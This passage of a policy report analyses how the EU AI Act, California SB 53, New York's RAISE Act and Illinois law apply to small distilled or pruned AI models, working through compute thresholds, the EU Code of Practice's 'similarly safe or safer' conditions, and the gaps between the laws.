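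The AI Act has two sets of duties for general-purpose models. The basic duties usually apply above 10^23 FLOP, so they would cover the 20-billion-parameter model. Its developer would have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but the basic duties don't include a safety report.

The Act's stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual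 turnover, whichever is higher.

A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. This may become easier as a small variant ages, because the Commission expects the level of "most advanced" to rise. A developer can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. For small variants, the details matter:

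- **The teacher's own training** does not count in distillation.
- **Synthetic data** counts if it isn't publicly accessible, including any samples the developer generated and threw away.
- **Existing weights** bring their training compute with them when a developer uses them as the starting point for a new model.

Suppose the 20-billion-parameter model is a student of its developer's flagship, which has a trillion parameters and took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The flagship generates one trillion of the student's 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the student's total to 3.8 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold. But if the developer keeps only a tenth of the generated text, the flagship has to generate 10 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is then about 2.2 × 10^25, more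 than twice the threshold.

The result could also depend on the kind of distillation. If the student learns from the flagship's probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens, the flagship has to process them all, which takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines don't cover this case, but the general rule suggests this compute should count.

A pruned model, unlike a distilled one, starts from the flagship's weights, so the flagship's full 3 × 10^26 FLOP counts toward its training compute. This puts it far above the threshold, even if it is no more capable than a distilled model of the same size.

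Some lawyers have read the guidelines differently. *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concluded that the compute for distilled and quantized models includes the original model's. That is right for quantization, but for distillation the guidelines explicitly exclude the compute used to train the teacher. The confusion may come from another passage, where the Commission treats everything a developer does after a large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A student with its own initial training run is probably a separate model, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

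The rules are much looser for a company that distills into someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Llama and Qwen models fell far below this threshold. Even if its 800,000 training answers averaged 10,000 tokens each, one pass over them would take about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP for the 70B student. A third of the training compute for a typical one-billion-parameter model is about ten times that. The organization best placed to report on such a student may therefore have no duty to do so under the Act.

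### Luna's training summary and the role of user numbers

The duty to summarize training data applies to both small models and flagships. In August 2026, however, the research group AIAL could find OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for Sol or Terra. AIAL graded the Luna summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, mainly because OpenAI had given general information where the official template encourages detail. Even a better summary would not show whether the model is dangerous.

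The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, an annotated copy of this part of the Act, lists criteria that include the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. If Luna is below the compute threshold, it would be an obvious candidate for designation.

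Designation takes effect only when the Commission informs the developer, so a model could be in use for months before the stricter duties apply. The Commission also may not work on the criteria for systemic risk soon. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission put off that work and gave priority to reviewing the compute threshold.

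### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Developers can meet the stricter duties by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This is a legal version of the reliance argument. The developer must make it separately for each systemic risk, such as hacking or chemical and biological weapons, and must meet six conditions.

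**The reference model has acceptable risks.** The developer must have fully assessed the reference model, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. Premise 1 of the reliance argument is stricter because it requires the reference model to be below the capability threshold. Under the Code, a dangerous model can qualify if its safeguards are good enough, so OpenAI could use GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference for Luna despite Sol's High ratings.

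Models on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 don't need the full assessment, so GPT-4.1 could qualify even though OpenAI published no dangerous-capability results for it. This exception matters less over time because new small models tend to outscore old flagships.

**The developer knows the reference model well.** The Code assumes this if the developer made the reference model. A company that distills from someone else's model needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. None of the four premises matches this condition, but premise 2, that the small variant is no more capable, would be hard to establish without knowing the reference model well.

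**There is no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.** This supplements premise 1 by preventing a developer from relying on an old assessment after learning that the model is more dangerous than it seemed.

**The small variant creates no materially different risk scenario.** No premise covers this directly. It could matter for a cheap model, because some attacks may be practical only if an attacker can afford thousands of attempts.

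**The small variant scores no higher on relevant benchmarks.** This corresponds to premise 2. The tests can be quick, but every score must be equal to or lower than the reference model's, though the Code allows a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Gemini 3.6 Flash would probably have failed this condition for risks from AI systems that improve other AI systems, because it scored 21 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on machine-learning engineering.

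The same condition largely covers premise 3, that the developer tests the small variant with comparable effort. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities and must at least match what a realistic attacker could do. A general statement that a model is "less capable", like the one Google published for Gemini 3 Flash, would not be enough.

**No known difference materially increases the risk.** This condition includes premise 4, that the small variant's safeguards are no weaker, but is broader. Elsewhere, the Code lists the number of users, the way a developer releases a model and the ease of running it at scale as sources of risk. OpenAI would therefore need to show that Luna's lower ability makes up for its missing activation classifiers and its much wider use. Meeting this condition would be even harder for a developer that releases a small model's weights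 while keeping its flagship's private.

These conditions require better evidence than most public arguments for small models have provided. A developer that meets them must still send the AI Office a report explaining why it meets each one, but it doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators, give outside researchers access after release or publish a summary of its safety report. Regulators may therefore see a careful comparison between Luna and its reference model that the public does not.

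The Code is also unclear about a model that meets the conditions for some risks but not others. A developer can skip the regular six-month updates only if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, but the Code doesn't repeat this requirement for the public summary. The sensible reading is that the requirement applies there too. Otherwise, a developer could avoid publishing a model's results for one risk because the model was safe with respect to another.

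If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is too slow for small variants, because a developer could sell several generations of a small model before the first one's deadline. Google replaced Gemini 3.6 Flash after 23 days, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days.

### California: a threshold ten times higher

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. The definition therefore covers a pruned flagship much as the EU rules do, but it doesn't mention a teacher's training or the compute used to generate synthetic data.

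A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

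In their own safety frameworks, these developers also decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. That gives them a lot of discretion over small updates. A new version of Luna could need a report under one company's definition but not under another's, even if both versions started above the threshold.

A small variant whose training compute is below 10^26 operations needs no transparency report. Its developer doesn't have to tell the state about a serious safety incident involving it, although the law encourages reporting. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk probably doesn't cover such a model either, because the law defines that risk in terms of frontier models.

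The timing of the report leaves another gap. A developer could keep its flagship for internal use and sell only a distilled student. If the student was below the compute threshold, the developer would not have to publish a transparency report on either model, whatever its revenue. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million would still need a safety framework for the flagship and would have to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using it internally. Such a release could easily happen, since OpenAI sold o3-mini before o3 was generally available.

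### New York and Illinois: no distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act originally addressed distillation directly. The 2025 version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. According to a JD Supra client alert, it also covered models distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. That version defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

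The version of New York's law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 has neither the distillation clause nor the dollar threshold, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment's official text, published by the New York State Senate, identifies frontier developers by the computing power they use, in the same terms as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the final definition of a frontier model covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training.

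The old clause would have missed some important student models anyway. The 70B student that DeepSeek made from R1 probably cost only a few thousand dollars of compute per pass over the data to fine-tune, far below the clause's $5 million threshold. The clause would also have covered that student only if R1 counted as a frontier model. And because hardware and training methods improve, a fixed threshold would have covered fewer students each year.

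Illinois has no such clause either. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of a frontier model as California's law and has nearly identical rules about when a transparency report is due. From 2028, it also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they have followed the rules for their frontier models. The audits should make it harder to call a substantial change minor, but they won't have to cover small variants below the threshold.

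### One distilled model under four laws

The table applies all four laws to the 20-billion-parameter student from the earlier example, in the case where its developer keeps a tenth of the flagship's text. It assumes the developer has over $500 million in annual revenue. The dollar figures for New York's 2025 version assume chips that cost $2 an hour and run at roughly 500 trillion operations a second, half their top speed.

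| Law | What counts for the student | Threshold | Safety report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, to the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | No |
| New York, 2025 version | $2 million, or $24 million with the flagship's text | $5 million | Only if generating the text counts |
| New York, from January 2027 | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | No |
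| Illinois | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | No |

Even if the states counted the compute used to generate the flagship's text, the student would have less than a quarter of the compute needed to qualify. In the EU, the developer could still avoid publishing a summary by showing that the student is similarly safe or safer.

The outcome changes if the developer makes the model another way. If the developer keeps all the text the flagship writes, the student falls below the EU threshold, and no law in the table requires a safety report unless the Commission designates the model. If the developer prunes the flagship to 20 billion parameters, the flagship's 3 × 10^26 FLOP count toward the smaller model's total, which puts it above the threshold in every law. Three models of the same size, possibly with similar abilities, could therefore need a report under all the laws, only in the EU, or nowhere.

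### Arguments over compute thresholds

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can apply it before training begins. They have to plan and reserve computing power, so they usually know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold, and they can prepare tests and safeguards during development. With a capability threshold, a developer may learn that a model is covered only after building it, when there is a strong incentive to release it quickly.

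The European Commission also defends its 10^23 threshold by arguing that compute is a simple measure. Compute, it says, combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in a single figure that developers can estimate fairly easily, whereas a complete list of relevant capabilities would be impractical. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect measure of capability and that its approach may change.

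California's lawmakers also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" aimed at developers of the most powerful and expensive models. But the law states that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation.

That concession matters for small variants because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute. OpenAI already rates Luna as High in hacking and in biology and chemistry. If Luna is below 10^26, California's law does not cover a model that OpenAI considers capable of contributing to severe harm.

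Other critics worry that the EU's threshold may cover too many companies. In a statement available through the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations may be going out of date. They had assumed the rules would apply to 5 to 15 providers, but more companies can afford that much computation as computing gets cheaper. If the Commission simply raises the threshold, however, it will also exempt more small variants made by the largest companies.

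Counting the teacher's entire training compute would fix this for distilled models, but then even a tiny student that learned a few simple tasks from a flagship would count as a frontier model. Small companies also often couldn't comply, because they don't know how much compute another company's model took to train. As a compromise, the EU counts the compute used to generate private training data. This avoids both problems, but it measures how much text the teacher produced rather than how much the student learned.

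New York's 2025 bill used a more promising test, based on both the student's origin and its similarity to the teacher. A better version would drop the dollar limit and apply only when the same company makes both models, since that company knows how it trained the student and can compare the two directly.

Capability tests are the other main alternative, and they would cover small models regardless of how a developer made them. But the result depends on the tester's effort, so a company could avoid regulation by testing badly. A law could reduce this problem by using compute to decide which developers it covers and then requiring a short comparison for every model they sell. The Code already describes most of what that comparison should include.

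Lawmakers could also set duties by the size of the company. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes a federal bill that would do this, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. This approach makes sense for small variants because a company that can afford to test a flagship can afford to run the same automated tests on its cheaper models. It would not cover a small company that distills a capable model from someone else's, so a law would still need a criterion based on capability or distillation.

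By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can apply the definition before training, how simple it is and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold is simple and developers can apply it before training, but it is hard to verify because they rarely publish their compute figures. The state could make verification easier by requiring large developers to disclose whether each model they sell is above the threshold and whether they distilled it from a frontier model.
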